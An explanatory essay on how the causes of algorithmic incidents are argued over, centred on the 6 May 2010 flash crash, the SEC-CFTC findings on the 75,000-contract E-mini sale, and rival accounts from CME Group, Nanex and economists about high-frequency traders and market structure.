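# How the causes of algorithmic incidents are established and disputed: from market crashes to AI

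## The crash of 6 May 2010 and the terms used to explain it

An algorithmic incident is a failure or harm in which automated systems, from simple trading programs to AI models, played a part. After a serious incident, a regulator or company usually investigates and publishes a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong. The central part of a post-mortem is a causal account, in which the investigators pick some events and conditions as the reason for the failure. Other people often look at the same evidence and choose different causes.

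The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which traders call the flash crash, is among the most closely recorded algorithmic incidents. Share prices fell by more than five percent within minutes that afternoon and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Two federal agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how staff had to reconstruct millions of trades from hundreds of millions of data points. The record is even more detailed for the futures market where the steep fall began. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses a file of every regular trade in that market over four days, covering more than 15,000 accounts. The file identifies the buyer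 and seller in each trade and gives its time to the second.

People still disagree about what caused the crash, though they rarely dispute which events took place. *Market liquidity*, an article published by the business school IESE in July 2026, says that "no single event fully explains this episode". It presents the argument of the economists Xavier Vives and Giovanni Cespa, who point to a market that had lost its ability to absorb orders. Others point to one large sale, the fastest traders, or the rules of the exchanges.

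### The afternoon in Eastern time

US markets were uneasy before the crash. Share indexes had risen in 12 of the previous 14 months and some traders expected a correction, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which CME Group, the owner of the Chicago futures exchange, published four days after the crash. The Greek debt crisis had led to violence on the streets of Athens the day before the crash. Prices fell through the morning and early afternoon, a decline that the CFTC and SEC staffs described as significant but not extraordinary.

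The sudden drop appeared first in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The times below are Eastern. Chicago sources, including CME Group, use Central time, which is an hour earlier. (Kirilenko and colleagues mark the 2:32 start of the large sale as Central, but that is a slip.)

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A program acting for a mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts |
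| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 percent in four minutes |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 points, and the exchange's system pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to climb |
| 2:45:47 | 3M shares reach their low, $67.98 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble shares reach their low, $39.37 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares trade at $0.01 |
| About 2:51 | The mutual fund company's program finishes selling |
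| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the drop |

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, at its lowest.

The word "crash" covers two different events. One was a broad fall, which the E-mini led and most shares followed. At their lows for the day, about 86 percent of securities were less than 10 percent away from their 2:40 prices. The other was a collapse in single shares and in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like one share. Much of that collapse came after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture fell to one cent almost two and a half minutes after the E-mini's low. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40.

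The exchanges later cancelled trades made far from the market price. For Accenture, the cutoff was $16.40, the company's finance chief explained in Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*. Some odd trades just above the cutoff survived, so the official records still showed a 52-week low of $17.74, although the share never sold below $38.75 on the New York Stock Exchange that day.

### How the markets worked

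A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. The E-mini contract settles in cash, without delivery of shares, at $50 for each point of the index, so at 1,056 points one contract represented $52,800 of stock. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to hedge. For example, a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to offset its loss if share prices fall. The contract trades only electronically, and according to CFTC testimony it made up 78 percent of trading in US stock-index futures on 6 May.

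An order book is an exchange's running list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A bid is a price at which someone will buy, and an offer is a price at which someone will sell. An order waiting in the book is called passive, or resting, while one that trades immediately against a waiting order is called aggressive. The E-mini's matching system fills the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest.

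Suppose the book holds bids for 500 contracts at 1,100.00, 400 at 1,099.75 and 300 at 1,099.50. An aggressive order to sell 1,000 contracts uses up the first two bids and part of the third, and the price drops by half a point. If every bid were a tenth of that size, the same order would clear all three levels, have 880 contracts left to sell, and continue to lower bids until it was filled. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far, and the second book has less of it. By 2:45:28 on 6 May, resting bids in the E-mini came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the depth at the start of the day.

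A market maker supplies liquidity by keeping both a bid and an offer in the book and earning the small gap between them. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold positions briefly. The two groups overlap considerably in the E-mini. Kirilenko and colleagues first selected accounts that bought and sold steadily on 3 to 5 May while holding little. Each had traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days, finished the day with a position averaging no more than 5 percent of its volume, and stayed close to that position minute by minute. They then labelled the 16 busiest accounts "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers", though no rule obliged either group to keep trading. On an average day, about 15 of the busiest accounts made up 34 percent of all volume, while 189 market makers made up roughly 10 percent.

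Arbitrage ties the futures market to the stock market. The E-mini and a large exchange-traded fund known as SPY both follow the S&P 500, so their prices should move together. When the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, an arbitrageur buys the E-mini, sells SPY or the underlying shares, and keeps the difference. The trade helps to support the E-mini's price and pushes stock prices down. Heavy selling of futures in Chicago can therefore lower share prices in New York even when no one but the arbitrageurs has started selling shares.

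The five-second pause was a safeguard against another chain reaction. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell at whatever price is available if the market falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. When the Chicago exchange's system detects that waiting stop orders would move the E-mini more than six points from its last price, it halts trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then restarts the market. The same mechanism had paused trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

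Individual shares had no such safeguard that applied across all trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading in a share when the price moved too fast, and it did so for Accenture at 2:46:10. Other venues did not slow trading, and orders moved to them. The real bids on those venues ran out, leaving only stub quotes. These were placeholder prices, such as a bid of one cent, that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote both a bid and an offer, and they never expected to trade at them. An order to sell at any price trades at the best remaining bid, which for Accenture was briefly one cent.

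### Trigger, background condition, amplifier

Somebody strikes a match in a room filled with gas from a leaking pipe. The room explodes, the fire reaches tins of paint thinner in the hallway, and the house burns down.

The match is the trigger, the event that set off the failure at that moment. The gas is a background condition, something already present without which the trigger would have done little. The paint thinner is an amplifier, because it increased the damage once the failure had begun.

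A factor is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The match, the gas and the oxygen in the room are all but-for causes of the explosion, because removing any one of them would have prevented it. This test identifies causes without ranking them, which is one reason it seldom settles an argument. The result also depends on which outcome is being explained. Without the thinner, the room would still have exploded but the house would have survived, so the thinner is a but-for cause of the loss of the house but not of the explosion.

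In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2012), its chairman, Ben Bernanke, drew a similar distinction between the triggers of the 2007–09 financial crisis, such as losses on subprime mortgages, and its vulnerabilities, the structural weaknesses that spread and enlarged the first shocks. Bernanke's "vulnerabilities" include both background conditions and amplifiers. Separating the two is useful for 6 May because some of what enlarged the fall took effect only after the fall had started. Waiting stop-loss orders, for example, are a background condition, but the sales that result when falling prices activate them are an amplifier.

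Any but-for claim about the crash rests on a model of how thousands of traders would have acted under different conditions, because nobody can rerun the afternoon of 6 May without the large sale, or with a fuller order book, and see what prices do. People can doubt that model while accepting every recorded trade. The but-for test is easier to apply to the burnt house, where anyone can use it with some confidence because gas and matches behave in known ways.

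### The same events and different causes

A fire officer may attribute a gas explosion to a match and a gas engineer may attribute it to a pipe, even if they agree on all the facts. People tend to name as *the* cause whatever was abnormal, or whatever they would most like to change. Most would name the leak if the explosion happened in a home, where gas doesn't normally fill a room, but would name whoever brought matches if it happened in a plant where the air is always full of gas.

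Within days of the crash, CME Group said it had found no support for the idea that trading programs in its own futures market caused the fall, and it credited the five-second pause in trading with drawing buyers back. It suggested that mismatched rules across stock-trading venues might be responsible, but called the evidence inconclusive. Eight days later, the CFTC and SEC staffs described the same pause and the same mismatch. They reported no evidence that a typing error, hacking or terrorism had triggered the crash, though they could not fully rule out any of these. They kept six lines of inquiry open, including the mismatched rules and whether selling in index products such as the E-mini had set off the selling in individual shares.

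CME Group had an interest in the answer, since the steep fall had started on its exchange. But the explanations also differ partly because they concern different outcomes. Mismatched rules could help explain why Accenture fell to one cent after the E-mini had started to recover, but they are much less useful for explaining why the E-mini fell. Even among individual shares, they explain some falls better than others. By CME Group's own times, the New York exchange slowed trading in 3M at 2:50:36, almost five minutes after 3M had reached its low, so orders diverted by that slowdown cannot have caused the low.

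The order of events does not settle what caused the crash. CME Group observed that the E-mini fell slightly ahead of SPY and considered this normal, because new information tends to reach prices first in futures markets. But the E-mini would also have fallen first if the selling had begun in Chicago and spread from there. The CFTC and SEC staffs recorded two opposing opinions about the New York exchange's slowdowns. One was that they worsened the fall by sending orders elsewhere, which drained liquidity, and the other was that they slowed it by giving buyers time to return.

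Readers also disagreed about the two agencies' final report, published on 30 September 2010, which traced the fall to a large automated sale in an already nervous market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded from the report that "there was no one culprit" and listed the sale last among several things that went wrong, after the bad news from Europe and the vanishing liquidity. A columnist for the trade publication WatersTechnology, in *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun*, understood the report to have traced the crash to a single trade. Both mention the same 75,000 contracts.

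### Cause and blame

The columnist also called the selling program "the face of evil behind the crash". The phrase is playful, but it goes straight from cause to blame. A cause helps to produce an outcome, but blaming somebody for it also means judging that they were at fault, which requires knowing what they knew, what duties they had and what else they could have done. A guest with no sense of smell who strikes the match causes the explosion but has done nothing wrong. The landlord who ignored two reports of a leak is at fault, and would be even if a neighbour had shut off the gas in time to prevent the explosion.

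A program has no duties, so any fault in the sale of 75,000 contracts would have to lie with the people who chose its settings or let it run. Fault can be easier to establish than a causal share. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation in 2015, but how much his orders had to do with the crash is still disputed. The CFTC and SEC staffs noted in May 2010 that the mutual fund company selling the contracts, like other traders, had carried out hedges of similar size before. That history makes the seller less blameworthy, since it gave some reason to expect the sale to go normally, but it does not establish whether prices would have collapsed that day without the sale.

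## What the official report said

On the evening of the crash, the SEC (2010) and the CFTC promised to publish their findings "along with recommendations for appropriate action". Their staffs wrote two reports. The CFTC's web page for the documents, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, dates the preliminary findings 18 May, twelve days after the crash, and the final ones 30 September. The agencies' chairs, Gensler and Schapiro (2010), announced the final report on 1 October, so most press coverage bears that date. An advisory committee made the recommendations separately, in February 2011.

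### What the investigators had to work with

Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) judged the 151-page preliminary report "not very illuminating". The state of the records was part of the problem. Futures were easier to examine because the E-mini trades on a single exchange. The CFTC could also order large traders to provide information, using what is known as a special call. It sent special calls to more than 40 of them, and by mid-May it held over 307,000 files.

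The SEC had the price, time and size of trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best bid and offer on each exchange at each millisecond, for over 7,800 securities. It had no single record of orders at less favorable prices, which are the vast majority, so the staff could not yet tell whether the order books for shares had thinned out before the steep fall began at 2:40. Shares trade on dozens of venues. Each exchange kept its own log in its own format, and the staff had to align the clocks. Getting data from one New York order-tracking system could take ten days. The same trader might also appear under different names at different brokers, which made it hard to add up what any one firm had done.

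Before they had an explanation for the events of 6 May, the CFTC and SEC staffs usefully listed what one would have to cover: the sudden fall and rebound of shares in general, the lows near zero in about 200 securities, the absurdly high prices in some others, and the large number of exchange-traded funds among the extremes. A big sale of index futures might explain the general fall but leave most of the list unexplained.

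The staffs had already noticed the seller. Of the ten busiest E-mini accounts between 2:00 and 3:00, nine both bought and sold. The other entered only sell orders and made up about 9 percent of trading volume while it was active. That month, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler told Congress that nothing suggested the trader had done anything wrong, according to a Reuters story carried by NBC5.

Federal law generally bars the CFTC from disclosing such a trader's identity, and the final report mentions only a "large fundamental trader", meaning one that trades to invest or hedge, not to make markets. News organisations widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market (Rooney, 2010, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*).

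### From a nervous market to the E-mini's low

The final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins with background conditions in the market before the sale. By 2:30 the VIX, an index of the share-price swings that option traders expect, had risen 22.5 percent since the morning. Bids waiting in the E-mini's order book had shrunk by more than half.

The program started at 2:32. The mutual fund company wanted to hedge shares it already owned by selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It could have hired a dealer to handle the sale, or had people enter the orders by hand. It chose an algorithm set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

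The sell algorithm took no account of price or time, so only a fall in trading volume would slow it. A program that factored in price might stop selling below, say, 1,100 points, or slow down as the price dropped. One that factored in time might spread the contracts evenly over the afternoon.

The company had made a sale of this size within the previous year, using manual orders and several algorithms that considered price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, but about 20 minutes on 6 May. This comparison is the closest thing in the report to a test of the sale's effect, but it is only a rough one because both the method and the market had changed. Either a slower sale or a calmer market might have been enough to avoid the disruption.

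At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were arbitrageurs, who passed the selling on to the stock market by buying E-minis and selling shares or the index fund SPY. High-frequency traders also bought, building up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, and they seldom hold much more than that. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they "aggressively" sold about 2,000 of them, according to the account of the report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were now selling alongside the program, and the E-mini fell by about 3 percent in those four minutes.

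High-frequency traders then began rapidly buying and reselling contracts to one another, which the staffs called "hot-potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Suppose firm A sells ten contracts to firm B, B sells them to C, and C sells them back to A. The exchange records a volume of 30 contracts, but no one's position has changed. Something close to this happened thousands of times in those 14 seconds, while very few outside buyers arrived.

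In the last drop, at 2:45:27, the E-mini lost 12.75 points in half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts by several different traders. The gap between the best bid and the best offer, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers entered orders, and when trading resumed, 1,753 contracts changed hands at 1,056.75, slightly above the low.

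In this account, the large sale is the trigger and the high-frequency traders' selling is an amplifier. But the sell algorithm is also an amplifier, because of how it used trading volume.

### Why heavy trading made the program sell faster

Tying a sale to volume is usually sensible. On an ordinary day, heavy trading means that many people are buying, so a large seller can sell more without moving the price much. The CFTC's staff acknowledged in the preliminary report that high volume by itself can indicate improved liquidity, but they also looked at other measures. Between 2:30 and 3:00 on 6 May, E-mini volume was about ten times its usual level for that time of day, while the gap between bids and offers widened and the order book emptied.

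Suppose, for illustration, that traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute. A 9 percent rule leads the program to sell 1,800 in the next minute. If fast traders then begin passing contracts among themselves and total volume rises to 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000.

If investors who want to keep the contracts will buy 2,000 a minute in either market, they can absorb the whole sale in the quiet one. In the busy one, the other 7,000 contracts a minute go to traders who want to resell them quickly. At 9,000 a minute, the program would take 22 seconds to sell 3,300 contracts, equal to the high-frequency traders' entire position.

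The program's own sales count towards volume, but they could not have caused runaway selling by themselves. If everyone else trades a steady 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 1,800 a minute and level off just below 2,000, because each contract it sells adds only 0.09 of a contract to the next minute's target. Its sales would grow without limit only if each contract sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading in the following minute (1 divided by 0.09), counting the sale itself. Hot-potato trading could in principle generate that much volume for a short while.

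The economist Pete Kyle, a co-author of the trade-by-trade study of the E-mini, describes the same mechanism in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He concludes that the surge in volume sped up the 75,000-contract sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash?* (2010) calls this a "negative feedback loop", though engineers would call it positive because each round adds to the next.

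The report's own figures raise doubt about how strong the loop was. From 2:41 to 2:44, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts, which the staffs put at just over a third of total volume. The total was therefore about 420,000, and the program's 9 percent target would have been roughly 38,000. But the staffs found that the program sold only about 35,000 contracts in the whole 13 minutes from 2:32 to 2:45. It must have fallen behind its target during the steepest part of the fall. This can happen when a program leaves sell orders in the book and too few buyers take them.

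The program sold the other 40,000 contracts in the six minutes or so after 2:45, mostly while the price was rising. Its rate was about 6,700 contracts a minute, compared with 2,700 before. Because it sold fastest during the recovery, its speed looks less decisive than the state of the order book. This doesn't refute the report, since a sale does less damage once buyers have returned. The exchange, the data firm Nanex and several academics later challenged this part of the account.

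Other accounts also sold heavily. According to the preliminary report, the ten accounts with the largest net sales between 2:30 and 2:45 sold 72,186 more contracts than they bought. The program's 35,000 contracts were a little under half that number.

### The collapse in single shares

The sell algorithm traded no shares, so its sales did not directly explain why Accenture shares traded at one cent. The staffs attributed that price to what they called a second liquidity crisis.

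Many firms that make markets in shares run systems that pause automatically when prices move beyond set limits. On 6 May a great many of these systems paused at about the same time, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. They didn't know whether the price data was wrong, or whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding one side of a deal. Several firms told the investigators that they feared "a cataclysmic event of which they were not yet aware". Some firms came back with much wider gaps between their bids and offers, some stayed out, and others tried trading by hand but couldn't keep up.

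Another source of buying disappeared. Some brokers ordinarily fill small investors' orders themselves. As prices fell, these brokers began sending the orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few remaining bids. In some shares, the only bids left were the one-cent placeholders.

In the preliminary figures, short sales, in which the seller has borrowed the shares, made up about 70 percent of the trades against placeholder quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. Exchange-traded funds were hit far harder than ordinary shares, accounting for about 70 percent of the securities that fell by 60 percent or more. The staffs suspected that firms making markets in these funds could no longer hedge, since a fund is hard to price when the prices of the shares it holds are changing sharply.

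The two crises were therefore connected through the decisions of many separate firms. The falling E-mini pulled share prices down, the lower prices triggered the firms' limits, and the firms' withdrawal let some prices fall to a cent. Anyone who calls the futures sale a but-for cause of the one-cent trades has to accept each of those steps, including a guess about how long the firms would have stayed in a market that was falling more slowly.

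### The explanations the regulators set aside

The popular theory on the day of the crash was that a trader had typed the wrong number, a "fat finger" error. In May the staffs had found no sign of one but would not rule it out. By September they had traced the largest sale to a deliberate hedge of the intended size. In their initial analysis, they had also found no trigger in the options market.

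A later news story, which Morse reposted on a traders' forum, still described the sale as a mistake, reporting that the company "accidentally" told its program to sell everything within 20 minutes. The regulators wrote that the company chose its algorithm, and the algorithm had no 20-minute setting. The sale took 20 minutes because trading volume was so high. The company may well have failed to foresee that, but that is a different error from entering the wrong instruction.

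Quote stuffing, in which a trader places and cancels huge numbers of orders almost instantly, got more attention. It can slow down everyone else's price data, and Nanex argued that such bursts on the New York Stock Exchange had destabilised trading on 6 May. Before the final report came out, Rampton, Younglai and Spicer of Reuters reported that the CFTC was reviewing Nanex's data and that the SEC was also looking at the practice.

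In the final report, the staffs accepted that some public price data had arrived late but concluded that the delays were not the primary cause. High-speed trading firms mostly take prices directly from the exchanges, so a slow public feed would not have deprived them of current prices, although some compared the two feeds and paused when they disagreed. The firms that withdrew also gave many other reasons. The staffs did not entirely rule out quote stuffing, and said they would keep looking into trading practices that could cause such delays, whether or not anyone intended harm.

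Exchange executives were blunter. "We have zero evidence of any quote stuffing," Brian Hyndman of Nasdaq told a New York panel that October, according to a news story reposted as *order cancellation high frequency had* (2010). He said most of what happened was "quote withdrawals", which fits the regulators' interviews. But an exchange has reasons to deny that its customers were abusing its systems. Some later accounts also wrongly attribute his denial to the regulators.

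### One trade in the headlines

The staffs' main lesson about the sale was that, under stressed conditions, the automated execution of a large sell order "can trigger extreme price movements", especially if the program ignores prices. They added that such programs can drain liquidity through their interaction with other trading algorithms. In this explanation, the sale is the trigger, but the stressed market is equally necessary.

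Commissioner Chilton's summary, that there was "no one culprit", accurately reflects this. He also wrote that "the markets went into shock" when the sale came, and called the links between markets a major lesson of the day. These statements are consistent, because the sale could have triggered the crash without being its only cause.

Many news accounts reported the trigger and left out the rest of the explanation. Professional Adviser's *'Flash crash' started by single trade of index futures* did this in its headline, though its text also mentions selling by other programs. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) said both liquidity crises were "caused by a computer trading algorithm", which leaves out the decisions that share-trading firms made. In *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, the lawyer Cydney Posner told clients that they could read the report or just a New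 York Times article, whose message, in Posner's summary, was that a single $4.1 billion sale had set off the plunge.

The Economist's headline, "One big, bad trade", leaves out much of what its article covers. The writer discusses the nervous market, the high-frequency traders, both liquidity crises and the uncoordinated pauses, and the subheading describes the lessons as "complex". The writer also points out that the seller was an ordinary mutual fund company, not a high-speed firm, so critics and defenders of fast trading could each find something they liked in the report.

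Daly, a columnist at WatersTechnology, went furthest, writing in *The Telltale Trade* that the cause "wasn't a systemic issue", only a badly timed trade by someone who did not know the full depth of the market. That is hard to reconcile with the report, much of which describes how trading systems affected one another. If Daly were right, large sellers would only need to choose better settings. The regulators' account leaves more to fix, because the firms that stopped trading shares that afternoon were using safeguards that worked as designed.

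## Whether the sell order, the fast traders or the market's structure caused the crash

The company that owns the Chicago exchange disputed the regulators' explanation on the day they announced it. The data firm Nanex did so about two weeks later, and economists have been testing rival explanations since. Some of these critics' disagreements arise from differences in the records they had: the exchange's totals, the mutual fund company's own trades, the CFTC's file of trading accounts, or prices and volumes alone.

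### A small share of a large market

CME Group (2010) defended the sale by pointing to its size and timing. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded on 6 May, and less than 9 percent of volume while the program was running. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the program accounted for under 5 percent of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The exchange added that no one else in the market knew how large the order was.

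These figures look sound, but share of volume is a weak guide to pressure on the price. The day's total includes millions of contracts that traded hours earlier, and it counts a contract again each time one fast trader passes it to another. By the exchange's test, the 1,100 contracts that traders sold in the last half-second before the pause were far too few to matter, because they made up only about 0.02 percent of the day's volume. Yet more than a sixth of the fall since 2:32 happened in that half-second.

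The SEC adviser Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, gave a more useful measure, the number of contracts that people were waiting to buy. In the E-mini, these resting bids fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. Bids close to the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, so a trader watching only those would have missed the decline.

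Five percent of sales was large relative to an order book that thin. The regulators' figures imply that traders exchanged roughly 105,000 contracts a minute between 2:41 and 2:44. At that pace, 5 percent of the trading over three and a half minutes is about 18,000 contracts, more than all the bids left at 2:40.

The exchange's best evidence is that the program sold fastest while the price was recovering, so a sale of that size and speed could not sink the market by itself. But a trigger seldom causes a crash without other conditions, and those conditions may have passed by the time the price was recovering. The later sales therefore don't show whether the earlier ones set off the crash.

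It is harder to show that this particular sale was the trigger. In the 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues added up the trades of investors who mostly bought or mostly sold that day. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers sold a net 83,599 contracts and the buyers bought a net 49,665. The gap of about 34,000 is close to the roughly 35,000 contracts the program had sold. Without the program's sales, the two sides nearly balance, which seems to prove that the sale was a but-for cause.

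The program sold about as many contracts as the gap between selling and buying, but this doesn't show that it caused the crash. Some of the buyers came in only because the price had dropped, and would have bought less in a steadier market. Removing any other 34,000 contracts of selling would also have closed the gap. Besides the program's 35,000, investors of the same kind had sold a net 48,000 or so. If their selling would have been enough to empty the order book, the crash was overdetermined, meaning that more than one set of factors was sufficient and removing one might have changed nothing. When the report came out, a CFTC official conceded that it was unclear whether the crash would have been avoided without the trade, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *How a Trading Algorithm Went Awry* (2010).

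Berman's answer to the point about timing was that the regulators already knew the program's individual sales did not line up with every move in the price. They claimed that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took a few minutes to spread through the market. That is plausible, since fast traders spent those minutes buying contracts they would soon want to sell. But it is difficult to test, because if the length of the delay is not specified, almost any large sale in the preceding minutes could have been the cause.

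The exchange proposed reforms mainly for share-trading venues. Five years later, CME Group (2015) said it had concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash. That misdescribes the regulators' report. The regulators did not say that the exchange's systems had malfunctioned, but they did trace the steep fall to a sale in the futures market.

### What Nanex found in the seller's own trades

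Waddell & Reed, the fund manager that news organisations had identified as the seller, gave Nanex a record of its trades that day. The investment magazine aiCIO reported in October 2010 that Barclays, the fund manager's broker, had vouched for the data. Nanex compared these trades with the market's public record and concluded that the program had been "very well behaved". It did most of its selling after the low and stopped when the price dropped sharply.

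Nanex blamed the firms that bought the seller's contracts and resold them as fast as they could, sometimes 2,000 or more at once. It said the seller's trades did "not occur near the ignition point", according to Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash*. CFTC Commissioner Chilton told aiCIO that the sale was one domino among many but "it was first one to fall". He agreed that the reselling had played a part but still believed that the sale had started the crash.

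The regulators had also left out who ran the program. Flood revealed in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* that the algorithm belonged to Barclays, because Waddell & Reed was not a member of the Chicago exchange and had to trade through a firm that was. This matters for blame, because a broker that supplies a tool may have duties its client lacks, but it does not change the causal account, since the program would have sold the same contracts whoever wrote it.

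The CFTC told Flood that it had interviewed the seller and the broker and stood by its description, but would not say whether it had spoken to the engineers who handled the algorithm. People close to the trade said the algorithm had often handled much larger orders without trouble. Their claim is hard to check. The regulators counted only two other single-day E-mini sales at least as large as this one in the previous twelve months, so the bigger orders must have been older, spread over several days or in other markets.

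Nanex's main technical finding is that the program posted offers above the best bid and waited for buyers to accept them, so it never sold to a waiting bid. If this is correct, the common account of a program selling contracts at any price is wrong, and the program cannot have used up the last bids before the pause.

This finding may also explain why the two sides described the algorithm differently. The regulators wrote that it ignored price, while Nanex's founder, Eric Hunsader, was sure from the data that it took price into account. A program that only posts offers will slow down in a falling market even if it has no rule about price, because buyers stop paying its offer prices. The slowdown would also explain why the program fell behind its 9 percent target.

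But a program that only posts offers and waits for buyers can still hold the price down. If the best bid is 1,100.00 and 200 contracts are on offer at 1,100.25, a buyer who wants 300 contracts at once will take all 200 and pay more for the rest, which pushes the price up. If the program has added 500 contracts to the offer at 1,100.25, the same buyer fills the whole order there and the price doesn't move. The program has absorbed buying that would have supported the market, even though it hasn't sold to any of the bids. Repeated over 35,000 contracts, this could considerably weaken a market where traders were already nervous, though more slowly than selling straight into the bids would.

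In April 2012 Nanex emailed one of Kirilenko's co-authors to dispute the economists' claim that fast traders first "provided liquidity" to the sell program and then competed with it for liquidity. Nanex objected that the program's offers were the ones waiting in the order book. By the exchange's own labels, the program was providing liquidity and the fast traders were taking it. A trader later reposted the emails on a forum (kbit, in *Nanex ~ The SEC Redefines Liquidity (when it's convenient)*).

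The co-author admitted that the wording was confusing. The economists meant that the fast traders helped the seller by being willing to hold the contracts for a while, whichever side had posted its order first. Nanex called this "less than honest research", which seems too harsh. Nanex was right about the label, which the economists themselves used elsewhere in the draft, but the label doesn't affect who ended up holding contracts they wanted to get rid of.

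The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the seller's trading and reported in *A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets* that half of the program's sell orders were limit orders, which name a worst acceptable price, and half were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. A market order to sell uses up bids. If they are right, the program used up some bids, which Nanex was certain it never did.

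### What the fast traders did

The CFTC's file of E-mini trades is the best evidence on the fast traders. To see who traded with whom, Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the remaining accounts by their behaviour each day. An account that traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with a net position of at least 15 percent of its volume was a "fundamental" buyer or seller, probably an institution that meant to keep the position. "Opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that included arbitrageurs, moved in and out of positions more slowly than the fast traders and let their holdings vary more. Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts hardly affected the totals.

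The fast traders' and market makers' combined holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 for long. Opportunistic traders bought most of what the fundamental buyers did not. During the 13-minute fall, they bought 221,236 contracts and sold 189,790, a net purchase of about 31,000.

Fast traders also traded differently from a traditional market maker, who buys as the price falls. In a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible move, fast traders bought about 32 more contracts than in a second when it stayed still, while market makers sold about 14 more. When the price fell, fast traders sold and market makers bought.

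The 2014 version explains how this can be profitable. Suppose bids for only 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00 and more selling is coming. Fast traders sell 100 contracts to those bidders, then post their own bids one tick lower, at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back at that price and make a combined $1,250. From 3 to 5 May, they accounted for 55 percent of the aggressive selling in the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down, compared with 34 percent of aggressive selling overall. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this strategy only speeds up price moves by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but can deepen a fall when the market is already dropping and bids are running out.

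They also thought that the habit makes ordinary market making riskier, so market makers keep smaller holdings and are less able to absorb a shock. They could not measure this effect, so that part of the argument remains a conjecture.

The study went through several versions, and its conclusion about the fast traders changed along the way.

| Version | Conclusion about high-frequency traders |
|---|---|
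| Kirilenko and colleagues, December 2010 | They did not trigger the crash, but their responses to the selling "exacerbated market volatility" |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, May 2011 | The same, and they could have neither caused nor prevented the fall without drastically changing how they traded |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, May 2014 | They did not cause the crash but "contributed to it" |
| Kirilenko and colleagues, 2017 journal article | Their trading pattern "did not change when prices fell" |

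The first draft reported that fast traders behaved as usual and also claimed that they made things worse. These are compatible, since a driver who keeps to the usual speed after the road ices over can still make an accident worse. The 2017 journal article kept the finding about behavior but dropped the claim about effects. It explains that it draws no causal conclusions from its regressions because prices affect what traders hold and what traders hold affects prices. Someone who reads only the journal article could therefore mistakenly think it clears fast traders of making the crash worse.

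The finding that the fast traders' behaviour "did not change" also rests on a fairly imprecise test. The paper compares how their holdings moved with the price in normal trading and during the fall. For price changes within the same second, the 2014 version estimates about 31 contracts per tick in normal trading and a difference of about 1 during the fall. But with only 13 minutes of data, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 contracts either way. The fast traders could have become a third more aggressive, or a third less, and the test would probably have missed it.

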